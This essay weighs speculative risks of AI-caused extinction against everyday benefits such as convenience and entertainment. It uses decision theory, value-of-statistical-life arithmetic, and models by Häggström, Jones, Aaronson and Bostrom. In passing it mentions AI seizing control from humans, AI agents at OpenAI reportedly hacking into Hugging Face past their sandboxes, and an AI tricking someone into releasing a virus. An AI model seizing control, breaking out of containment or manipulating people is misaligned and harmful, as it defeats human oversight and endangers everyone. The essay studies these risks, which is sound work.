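# Weighing the Risk of AI Catastrophe Against Everyday Benefits

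## What is being weighed, and why the probabilities are in doubt

Advanced AI gives many people small benefits, such as help with drafting an awkward email, planning a week of dinners or making a photo of the dog look like an oil painting. Some researchers believe that AI could also, within years or decades, kill everyone or take control of the world from humans, and nobody can establish how likely that is. Whether the benefits can justify the risk is a question for ethics and for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. People who have thought hard about this question disagree about more than how likely a catastrophe is.

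### A taxi at an opening bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes a taxi ride with two close family members. A bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the driver, annoyed at the delay, offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would decline, because the jump would save five minutes at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

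Häggström compares the taxi example with the decision Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, faced in August 2025 about whether to release GPT-5, a new model. Releasing it would give many millions of customers a useful product, but Häggström argued that the model might also be able and inclined to seize control from humans. In both cases, the possible harm is many orders of magnitude greater than the benefit the decision-maker seeks.

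He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The passengers know the odds of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. The stakes of the AI decision are also larger on both sides, since a product for millions of people does far more good than saving five minutes, and eight billion lives are at risk rather than four. The driver at least asks the passengers, but Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives may be at stake.

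Häggström thinks that all these differences strengthen the case for restraint. The missing permission fairly clearly does, although it is hard to say what consent from a whole planet would look like. The larger stakes are less clear-cut, because a bigger benefit is also a reason to go ahead. The unknown odds are the most difficult to count in favour of restraint, because a sceptic can answer that a known 1% risk is an excellent reason to wait at the bridge, but a risk nobody can put a number on is a much weaker one.

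A taxi jump also happens only once, while AI companies keep releasing new models. Häggström points out that the risk accumulates. If each release carried an independent 2% chance of human extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

### Everyday goods and speculative harms

Everyday goods are small benefits enjoyed by many people, such as convenience, saved time and amusement, and AI already supplies them widely. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them every day. Three in ten said chatbots help their productivity, while 5% said they hurt it. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports from the same survey that a quarter of adults use chatbots for fun or entertainment, and nearly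 as many use them to make or edit images or videos.

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Making and working with images and other media accounts for only 7.8% of their messages but is growing faster than any other use. Scripps News' *Shoppers are turning to AI for help deciding what to cook* describes a produce-industry survey of 1,500 consumers, in which nearly half wanted AI meal plans to include easy recipes. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people, now answer email and compare insurance plans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

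These benefits are small, but people can check for themselves that they are real. They are also unevenly spread. About half of US adults never use a chatbot, but they too would die if an AI killed everyone. AI may also bring much larger benefits, especially in medicine, and those need a separate argument.

A speculative harm is a possible harm with no track record from which to estimate its probability. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) contrasts extinction by AI with familiar dangers. Forecasters can estimate the chance of rain tomorrow because they have physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on more than a hundred years of aviation data. There is no such record for extinction by AI, because it has never happened and nobody would survive to record it.

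A harm can be speculative without being unlikely. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some uncertainty remained on the Manhattan Project about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists studied the question and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know it then. A harm that was entirely possible might have looked much the same to them.

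The speculative harm being weighed is existential catastrophe from AI, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers differ on what counts as such a catastrophe, and their definitions affect how probable and how bad they judge it to be.

### Utility and expected value

The international relations scholar Yossi Mekelberg remarks that a 10% chance of rain may not be worth an umbrella, but a 10% chance of extinction is a completely different matter. A probability is little help in making a choice without knowing what is at stake, and decision theorists have a standard way to combine the two. They give each possible outcome of an option a utility, a number that represents how good the outcome is, then multiply each utility by the outcome's probability and add up the results. The total is the option's expected value.

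Suppose that waiting at the bridge has a utility of 0, arriving five minutes early has a utility of 1, and the death of everyone in the car has a utility of −1,000,000. The expected value of the jump is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −9,999.01

and the passengers should wait. The utilities are arbitrary, but at a 1% risk the verdict barely depends on them: it holds for anyone who thinks the deaths more than 99 times as bad as the five minutes are good.

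The result depends heavily on the probability, however. With these same utilities, the jump comes out ahead only if the chance of a crash is below about one in a million. Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter. He would not object if the driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal accident, since crossing a street is far more dangerous.

The same arithmetic gives large numbers for a whole planet, even when the probability is tiny. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single technical product. This figure is an average weighted by probability, and in the actual outcome either everyone dies or nobody does. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applies the same reasoning to reducing the risk. In *How worried should we be about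 extinction risk from AI?*, he calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

Häggström is unwilling to declare such a risk forbidden based on the figure of 8,000 alone. Decision theorists have argued for years about whether it makes sense to multiply a very small probability by a very large consequence. That problem doesn't arise at his own estimate of the risk from AI, which is well into double-digit percentages, but anyone who puts the risk at one in a million has to address it. Much therefore depends on which probability is used, and on whether anyone is justified in assigning one.

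### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In decision theory, people choose under risk when they know the probabilities, as a gambler does with a fair die. They choose under uncertainty when they know what might happen but not how likely it is, as when drawing a marble from a bag of red and black ones without knowing the mix. Analysts who insist on this distinction often take their terms from Frank Knight's 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, according to Experts in Uncertainty's *Deep Uncertainty*.

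Engineers use "risk" in another sense, to mean the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines AI risk this way. So a person who talks about "AI risk" may not be claiming to know the odds.

Deep uncertainty is worse than not knowing the mix of marbles. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, which probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. Any one of these problems is enough to meet the definition, and AI catastrophe involves all three.

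One much-discussed way AI could cause a catastrophe is through an engineered virus. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes two experts who differ on the odds because they disagree about how such an attempt would unfold. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a virus, since people in laboratories already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the attempt would more likely fail. He compares it to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole model.

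New evidence does not settle this kind of dispute, because people interpret it to fit what they already believe. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reported this as partly what pessimists had long feared. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now runs the company AMI Labs, gave a different explanation to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents had followed their instructions exactly, and he blamed the badly designed "sandboxes", the closed environments that should have contained them. He saw the incident as a preventable engineering failure, not a sign of worse to come.

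Touzet and colleagues list several reasons why the probabilities are hard to estimate. AI has little history to draw on, and outside researchers often lack access to the inner workings of the models. Even the developers can explain only a little of how a model works, because they create it by running an optimisation procedure that fits billions or trillions of internal numbers to data, rather than by designing it part by part. Observing a model in the laboratory is of limited help, since it may behave differently elsewhere.

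People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about values, such as how much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors, or how to rank a future in which humans live comfortably but no longer decide anything.

Some analysts doubt that deep uncertainty needs special treatment. They think a personal best-guess probability is enough, provided the analyst also checks how much the conclusion changes with the guess. Guesses about AI differ so much that this check makes up most of the analysis.

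### The spread of stated probabilities in autumn 2026

On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, the estimate was his own, not Anthropic's, and he rated the risk from current models as low. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, reproduces the post and disputes it, arguing that nobody has convincingly explained how even a superintelligence that wanted human extinction would bring it about.

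Other estimates circulating that autumn were much higher or much lower. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of doom at 99.99%. LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Gowers says he does not really know how worried to be, and notes that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position.

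Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Hubinger was talking about the death of every human within ten years, while others count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control as "doom", and many give no date. But LeCun and Hubinger were both talking about extinction, and their estimates still differ widely. People also dispute whether any of these figures deserves trust. Shendruk calls them hunches with a percent sign, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, says anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

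Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reported that Hinton once offered a range he thought nearly all experts could accept, with the chance that AI takes control very likely more than 1% and less than 99%. Yampolskiy's figure for doom is above 99%. Hinton's range is far too wide to guide a decision by expected value. With eight billion lives at stake, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths and a 99% chance means 7.9 billion, while Häggström's one in a million meant 8,000. Measuring the benefits of AI more carefully will not resolve a difference that large.

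### Five answers

Some people hold that enough small benefits can outweigh a catastrophe if its probability is low enough. Others say the main benefit would be the longer and richer life that advanced AI might bring, rather than convenience, and that this could justify some risk. Others reject the trade outright because they believe no amount of amusement, however many people share it, can make up for deaths. Advocates of precaution argue that society should hold back when it cannot tell how likely a disaster is. Sceptics respond to the same uncertainty by arguing that a harm with no track record deserves little weight beside benefits that people already enjoy.

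Better forecasts would narrow some of these disagreements, but not three others: what counts as a bad outcome and what to compare it with, what a ratio of harms to goods can show, and when it is fair to expose everyone to a risk.

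## The view that enough small benefits can outweigh a small enough risk

Driving to the shop for ice cream carries a small chance of death. The Health Care Blog puts the risk of dying in a crash at 0.014% a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles, which comes to about 1 in 17 million for a five-mile round trip. Hardly anyone thinks the trip is wrong. Some philosophers and economists conclude that convenience and small risks of death can be measured on the same scale. If they are right, the everyday goods that AI supplies could justify some chance of existential catastrophe, and the remaining question is how large a chance.

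### Lives for convenience

In *Comparing Harms*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross (1997) uses speed limits as an example. A national limit of 50 mph would almost certainly save many American lives each year at the expense of some convenience, yet most people do not believe the government has a duty to impose it. Norcross calls this belief "lives for convenience". A few people respond that he has persuaded them the limit should be 50. He answers that the same reasoning supports 40, or 30, or abolishing private cars, and that very few people will accept those conclusions.

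According to Access Magazine, Lee Friedman, Donald Hedeker and Elihu Richter attributed 12,545 deaths between 1995 and 2005 to the repeal of the federal 55 mph limit. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006) gives the example of coal miners, who risk their lives so that other people can have heating and electricity. Everyone knows that some miners will die horribly, yet few people feel they must give up electricity. Keating's *Pricelessness and Life* (2005) describes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's similar view that accident law treats life as beyond price but also puts a price on it, because people have to trade lives against other goods, even "mere convenience". Calabresi sees this as a tragic conflict and is less comfortable with it than most economists are.

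Norcross uses speed limits to defend a much stranger claim, that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to spare a large enough number of people a minor headache. Most people reject this but accept the speed limits, so he considers eight possible morally important differences between the two cases, and rejects them all. People might also raise several of these differences as objections to comparing AI with cars.

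Norcross argues that it makes no moral difference that nobody can identify the people who die because of a higher speed limit. He imagines a governor who learns that a disaster in New York has left a handful of survivors, and who orders them killed. It would be no better if the governor killed them by dropping a hydrogen bomb on the city, so that nobody ever found out who they were.

Societies that allow faster driving impose deadly risks on people who never agreed to them. Drivers arguably consent, since they know that roads are dangerous, benefit from faster travel, and can vote. But many of the dead are children, who had little say, and pollution from the extra fuel kills some people who never go near a car. Anyone defending AI development can cite this precedent when critics object that people haven't consented to the risk, but it doesn't show that societies have a right to impose it.

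Norcross also considers the distinction between killing people and letting them die. If killing one person were worse than letting any number die, it would be worse to shoot one man than to let a bomb destroy all life on Earth, including him. Killing might still be ten or a hundred times worse than letting die, but then proportionately more convenience could justify it.

Norcross's reply about uncertainty is less helpful for AI. Nobody can be completely sure that higher speed limits cause deaths, whereas the victim in the headache case certainly dies. Norcross answers that the killing would seem no more acceptable if the victim had to play Russian roulette with a thousand-barrelled revolver that had one empty chamber. This is a reasonable answer for speed limits, where the evidence is strong. But a 99.9% chance of death is very different from a speculative harm, so the example doesn't show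 how to treat a risk that might be 10% or might be one in a million.

In a later paper, *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) thinks it better for people to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying than to have a moderate headache all day. People make this kind of choice when they drive to a chemist for aspirin. If five million people run the risk, about five will die, so Norcross reasons that five deaths are better than five million headaches. Since one death is better than five, it must also be better than five million headaches.

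None of this proves that the bargains people accept are good. *65 mph winners and losers* found that the 65 mph limit loses at least as much time as it saves, counting the years lost to deaths, injuries and delays. Drivers may have accepted a bad deal without noticing. But this criticism itself measures deaths and minutes in the same unit, so it is a reason to do the sum carefully rather than refuse to do it.

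### The value of a statistical life

Economists usually compare risks and benefits in money. In September 2026 the economist Justin Wolfers used airbags to explain the method in his newsletter, Platypus Economics. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save about 5,000 lives, so each life saved costs $1.2 million. US government agencies decide whether that is worth paying by using the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that together save one life on average. The agencies generally put it at about $10 million.

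Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. At $10 million per life, the 5,000 lives are worth $50 billion, more than eight times what the airbags cost.

The $10 million is the total that 100,000 people would pay for each of them to be slightly safer, when nobody knows which of them would have died. It is not a price for any particular person. If the same rate holds when people take on risks, someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death should accept that chance in return for anything worth more than $100. At that rate, the risk of the trip for ice cream is equivalent to losing about 58 cents, which seems small.

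### The break-even probability

The same reasoning gives a limit on the acceptable risk from a technology. Let G be the value of what people gain if all goes well, L the value of what they lose if it does not, and p the probability of the loss. If doing without the technology counts as zero, the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

At the break-even probability, expected losses equal expected gains and this total is zero. Then G = p × (G + L), so

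p* = G / (G + L)

Going ahead is better when p is below p* and worse when p is above it. If L is far larger than G, p* is very close to G/L, so doubling the benefits roughly doubles the acceptable risk.

Suppose that AI gives the 340 million people in the United States benefits worth $100 billion a year, and that a catastrophe would kill them all. At $10 million a life the loss is $3,400 trillion, so

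p* = 0.1 trillion / (0.1 trillion + 3,400 trillion) ≈ 1 / 34,000

a year. Another way to see this is that each person gets about $294 worth of benefit, and at $100 for every 1-in-100,000 chance of death, $294 pays for a risk of about 1 in 34,000.

For an individual, this is not an alarming risk. It is just over a fifth of the yearly risk from driving 12,000 miles. It lies between two limits that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) quotes from the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. But a reactor accident would not kill everyone, so a nuclear regulator might well want a much stricter limit for AI.

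### What AI is worth to the people who use it

The $100 billion is close to a real estimate. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes a newspaper article in which Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson put the US consumer surplus from generative AI at $97 billion for 2024. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they do pay. It is a natural measure of everyday benefits because many people use chatbots for free, and GDP doesn't count their enjoyment.

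To measure what generative AI is worth to its users, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked AI users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share of people who refused each amount to draw a curve showing how many users would keep AI at any given price. The area under that curve, up to $500, is the average value of a month's access, which was $124.50 among the 1,908 users sampled in March 2026. Multiplying by 115 million adult users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year.

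Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a newer figure of $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. Using $183 billion instead of $100 billion raises the break-even probability to about 1 in 18,600 a year.

The estimate could be too low. One user in eight refused even $500, and a year without AI might be more than twelve times as bad as a month without it. The figure also leaves out the companies' profits and any effect on science. But it could instead be too high, because it leaves out harms such as addiction and lost skills, and people answering a hypothetical question may not behave as they say they would.

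It is hard to tell how much of this value comes from convenience and amusement. Nearly half the users in the March sample used AI for work, and they valued it more than others did. More than a third used it to make images or other media, but doing so made no statistically significant difference to how much money they wanted for giving it up.

Users also differ widely in how much they value AI, which the average doesn't show. Half of them would give it up for a month for $11.40 or less. For the median user, a year's access is worth about $137, which justifies a personal risk of about 1 in 73,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The same calculation justifies a risk of about 1 in 6,700 for someone who values AI at the average, and no risk for someone who never uses it. Using a single national figure implies that heavy users' enjoyment can make up for a risk to people who get nothing from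 AI.

### Two sides of the same scale

Even the higher break-even figure is far below many of the stated probabilities. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade means at least 1% a year if the risk is constant, which is nearly 200 times the break-even figure. To justify a 1% risk every year, AI's benefits would have to be worth about $34 trillion a year, more than the entire US economy produces. But if the yearly risk is only one in a million, $3.4 billion of benefits a year would be enough, and AI already provides more than fifty times that.

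Measuring risks and benefits on a common scale does not commit anyone to favouring AI development. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses the value of a statistical life to argue for much more spending on safety. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones points out that this is less absurd than it sounds, because the payment protects perhaps forty more years of life.

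Spending money does not remove the whole risk, so he works out a rough minimum from three cautious guesses. He assumes that raising safety spending by 1% would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of its level, that the risk is 1%, and that the rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 times a year's consumption. In his model the ratio of safety spending to consumption should then be at least

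0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

or about 1.8%. His fuller calculations support spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he tries, though not where the risk is low and the spending does little to reduce it. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. As he told Stanford GSB (2026), people do not have to believe that the probability is 90% before they want to do something.

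### What the sum leaves out

The $10 million figure is based on small risks to individuals, and it is doubtful how far it applies beyond them. Someone who would take $100 for a 1-in-100,000 chance of death would not agree to die tomorrow for $10 million. At 1 in 18,600, each person's own risk is small enough for the method, but extinction would also kill the family, friends and neighbors who normally survive a road death. If that makes extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths, $3,400 trillion understates the loss and the break-even probability is too high.

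Economists also measure the two sides differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked how much money people would accept to give up AI, because users already have it. Wolfers's example uses what people would pay for more safety. People generally want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and they already have whatever safety a new AI system would take away. Measuring safety by what people would accept to give it up would probably raise the value of a life and lower the acceptable risk.

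The calculation also counts only American lives, although extinction would kill everyone. Counting all eight billion people in the world, at the same $10 million each, would lower the break-even probability from 1 in 18,600 to about 1 in 440,000. But that comparison is biased against AI unless it also includes the benefits to people in other countries, which nobody has measured in the same way.

Counting people who do not yet exist makes a much larger difference. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in future. If each of their lives also counted for $10 million, a benefit of $100 billion would justify a risk of only about one in a trillion. Jones sets the value of future generations at zero in his main calculation, and Häggström thinks arguing about them is an impractical distraction when the people alive now may be in danger.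 Leaving future generations out makes the calculation easier to accept, but it also favours taking the risk.

The most serious problem is that the $183 billion measures what Americans would lose if all their AI tools disappeared, and stopping work on the next model would not make them disappear. The benefit a new system adds has to justify its risk, and existing models can already help someone with a difficult email.

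The surveys give a rough idea of how large that might be. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average value of a month's access rose by $26.50. If better models were responsible for the whole increase, the improvement was worth about $37 billion a year to 115 million users, which gives a break-even probability of about 1 in 93,000. Between March and July 2026, the value per user fell slightly, and the total grew only because more people were using AI. Four months is a short time and the fall may be noise, but it is little evidence that ordinary users badly want the next model.

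A defender of AI development can reply that most of a new model's risk might come at release, while its benefits continue for years. Ten years of benefits would justify about ten times the risk that one year would. The defender can also point to cures and economic growth, which might be worth far more than convenience, but that is a different argument from the one about everyday benefits.

The risk weighed against the benefits should also be only the risk that AI adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that AI companies state their limits on misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, in terms of expected harm. Companies would also separate the harm AI adds from the harm people would do without it. A shared unit would make companies' limits comparable, but the probabilities would still be missing. The proposal uses a different approach for AI that automates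 AI research.

### The Faust parameter

Some people have named an acceptable risk without doing this kind of calculation. The best-known figure comes from computer scientist Scott Aaronson's February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?* He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers, where they exist, to all of humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%.

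Aaronson's 2% is more than 300 times the yearly break-even figure for everyday goods, but he was weighing the risk against learning things like the true quantum theory of gravity and what came before the Big Bang, not against convenience. Someone could accept a 2% risk for that knowledge and still refuse a one-in-a-million risk for easier meal planning.

The same post does argue from everyday risk. Aaronson observed that ChatGPT had, as far as he knew, killed nobody, and asked whether curiosity should outweigh fear until AI did at least 0.001% of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. This test is reasonable for harms that build up gradually, but much less useful for a catastrophe that might come without smaller accidents first, because the death toll could stay at zero until the catastrophe killed all eight billion people.

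Readers often mistook the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a post from March 2023, he explained that he had meant only the risk he would accept. He then estimated the danger separately and reached about the same figure, a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with "extreme caution".

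Häggström declines to name his own Faust parameter, saying only that it is far below the present risk and that AI developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. His main objection is to using the parameter as a limit for each release. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7 too, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The chance of surviving n independent releases is then 0.98ⁿ, so extinction becomes more likely than survival at the 35th release.

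The releases may not be independent. If all the models would share any hidden deadly flaw, the total risk could stay close to 2% however many were released. The total could also grow faster than the formula implies, because later models will be more capable. But Häggström's objection does not depend on the exact number. Humanity can learn the answers to its greatest questions only once, so Aaronson's 2% has to cover all the releases combined. Divided equally among 35 releases, that is a risk of about 1 in 1,700 each.

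Accumulating risk is less of a problem for the calculation about everyday benefits, because the benefits recur each year along with the risk. At a constant risk of 1 in 18,600 a year, it would take almost 13,000 years for extinction to become more likely than not. A company that wanted to rely on the 1 in 18,600 figure would have to keep the combined risk from all models, including its competitors', below it each year.

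## The view that the real benefit is longer and richer life

Some people who favour developing advanced AI think "convenience and amusement" badly misdescribes what it offers. They expect it to cure diseases, slow or even reverse ageing, and make everyone much richer. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has built his vision of AI around a century's worth of scientific progress in a single decade.

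Even modest medical progress would be worth more than the current benefits of chatbots. If the life of someone with 40 years left is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. Generative AI is worth $183 billion a year to Americans, or about $538 each, which is the value of about 19 hours of life at that rate. A treatment that gave everyone one extra day would therefore be worth more than a year's use of generative AI.

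Whether AI will supply such treatments is a separate question, as is how much risk people should take to get them. Charles Jones and Nick Bostrom have both tried to work out how much risk the larger benefits could justify.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a society that has to decide how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use makes consumption grow at a rate g, and also carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to

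c = c₀ × e^(gT)

and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep things simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which any survivors consume c for ever.

Whether another year of AI is worthwhile depends on how much people have to lose. Jones measures this with v, the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. With a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, v is roughly 6 for an average American. Another year of AI then has an expected cost of δ × v and a gain of g, both as a share of a year's consumption. It is worth having as long as the gain is larger. But v rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so eventually they should stop. That point comes when

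v = g/δ

Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the US average over the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. If δ is 1%, the first year brings a loss worth 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%, so society should go ahead and continue until v reaches 10. If δ is 2%, the loss rises to 12% while the gain stays at 10%, so society should stop at once.

How long the first society should continue depends on how fast v rises. Under log utility, a common assumption in economics, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's utility, so v rises only with the logarithm of consumption. For v to go from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. In the model, a one-in-three chance of extinction is therefore worth accepting in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards.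 For comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures. He concludes that society should run the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% but not at all if it is 2%, and published estimates of the danger differ by far more than that.

### Why extra consumption runs out of value

Log utility has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune can justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists prefer utility functions that flatten out faster. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how fast they flatten. Log utility has a γ of 1. For any higher value, there is a limit to how well off consumption can make anyone.

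If γ is 2 and today's average American consumption counts as 1, Jones's assumptions give a yearly utility of

u = 7 − 1/c

with death at 0. Life today scores 6. Doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, doubling it again raises it to 6.75, and infinite wealth would bring it to 7. An infinitely rich person is only a sixth better off than an average American is now. With a yearly risk of 1%, society should now run the AI for 4.5 years instead of 40, accepting a 4% chance of extinction for a 57% rise in consumption. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%.

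In Jones's second model, launching the AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. He also considers two more optimistic cases, one in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately and another in which it halves the death rate as well as speeding up growth. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
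|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle column matters most for everyday goods, because they are mostly consumption. A better holiday itinerary or a funnier video is pleasant, but each additional one adds less to a life that already has plenty. When G and L are sums of money, the break-even probability G/(G + L) approaches 100% as G grows, but bounded utility prevents this. If γ is 2, no amount of convenience and entertainment, however good, can justify a one-off extinction risk above 7.1%. The limit would be 14.3% if living standards would otherwise stand still, but ordinary growth would deliver half of the improvement anyway.

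Saved time is a partial exception, since an hour freed from paperwork is a little like an extra hour of life. An hour a week is about 0.9% of a person's waking time. Even if that saving counted fully as extra life and lasted forever, it would justify a one-off risk of at most about 0.9%.

The ceiling also doesn't affect everyone equally. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of only 2.5, and would want to run the AI even at a yearly risk of 2%. Jones expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to gamble on growth. This complicates matters for anyone in a rich country who wants to refuse the gamble for the whole world.

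### Lives of 200 years

In Jones's model, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and makes far larger risks worth taking. This is because longer life and extinction are, in Jones's words, "in the same units". Both change a person's chance of being alive, so the value of longer life isn't limited by a utility function that flattens out as consumption rises.

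Almost all of the increase in acceptable risk comes from the extra years of life. With halved mortality and ordinary 2% growth, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of 25.8% when γ is 2. Raising growth to 10% as well brings it only to 29%. The case for accepting a substantial risk of extinction from AI therefore depends mainly on what AI would do for medicine.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also extends life. Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people born later. When he lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Births continue at the same rate in the model, so longer lives make the population larger,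 and nearly all of that larger future now counts. The result above 90% probably depends more on adding up welfare over an almost undiscounted future than on AI.

Jones mentions two other reasons for caution. His model treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. The model also leaves out the possibility of waiting, or of paying to make the AI safer first.

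### Paying for better odds

In his later paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Besides the rough minimum of 1.8%, he works out a fuller case in which the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

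Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

The prospect of longer life also makes safety spending more valuable. If success would make the rest of a person's life worth $15 million instead of $10 million, the best level of spending in the main case rises from 15.8% to 20.2% of GDP. Someone willing to accept a 25% risk of death for a 200-year life would gain a great deal from cutting that risk to 20%.

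Jones also cites *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in which Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner review the research on AI and existential risk, much of it from outside economics. He says they offer a rich framework for thinking about the same trade-off between AI's benefits and existential catastrophe.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) mostly leaves wealth aside and counts years of life. Critics often compare building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this comparison is wrong because a person who refuses to play is safe, while people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die of disease, ageing and other causes, as about 170,000 do every day.

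Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it, a small daily risk of death keeps adding up. His argument changes the baseline against which the gains and losses from superintelligence are measured, from safety to death within a few decades.

His simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it succeeds, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy is then 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

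(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the break-even probability again, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40.

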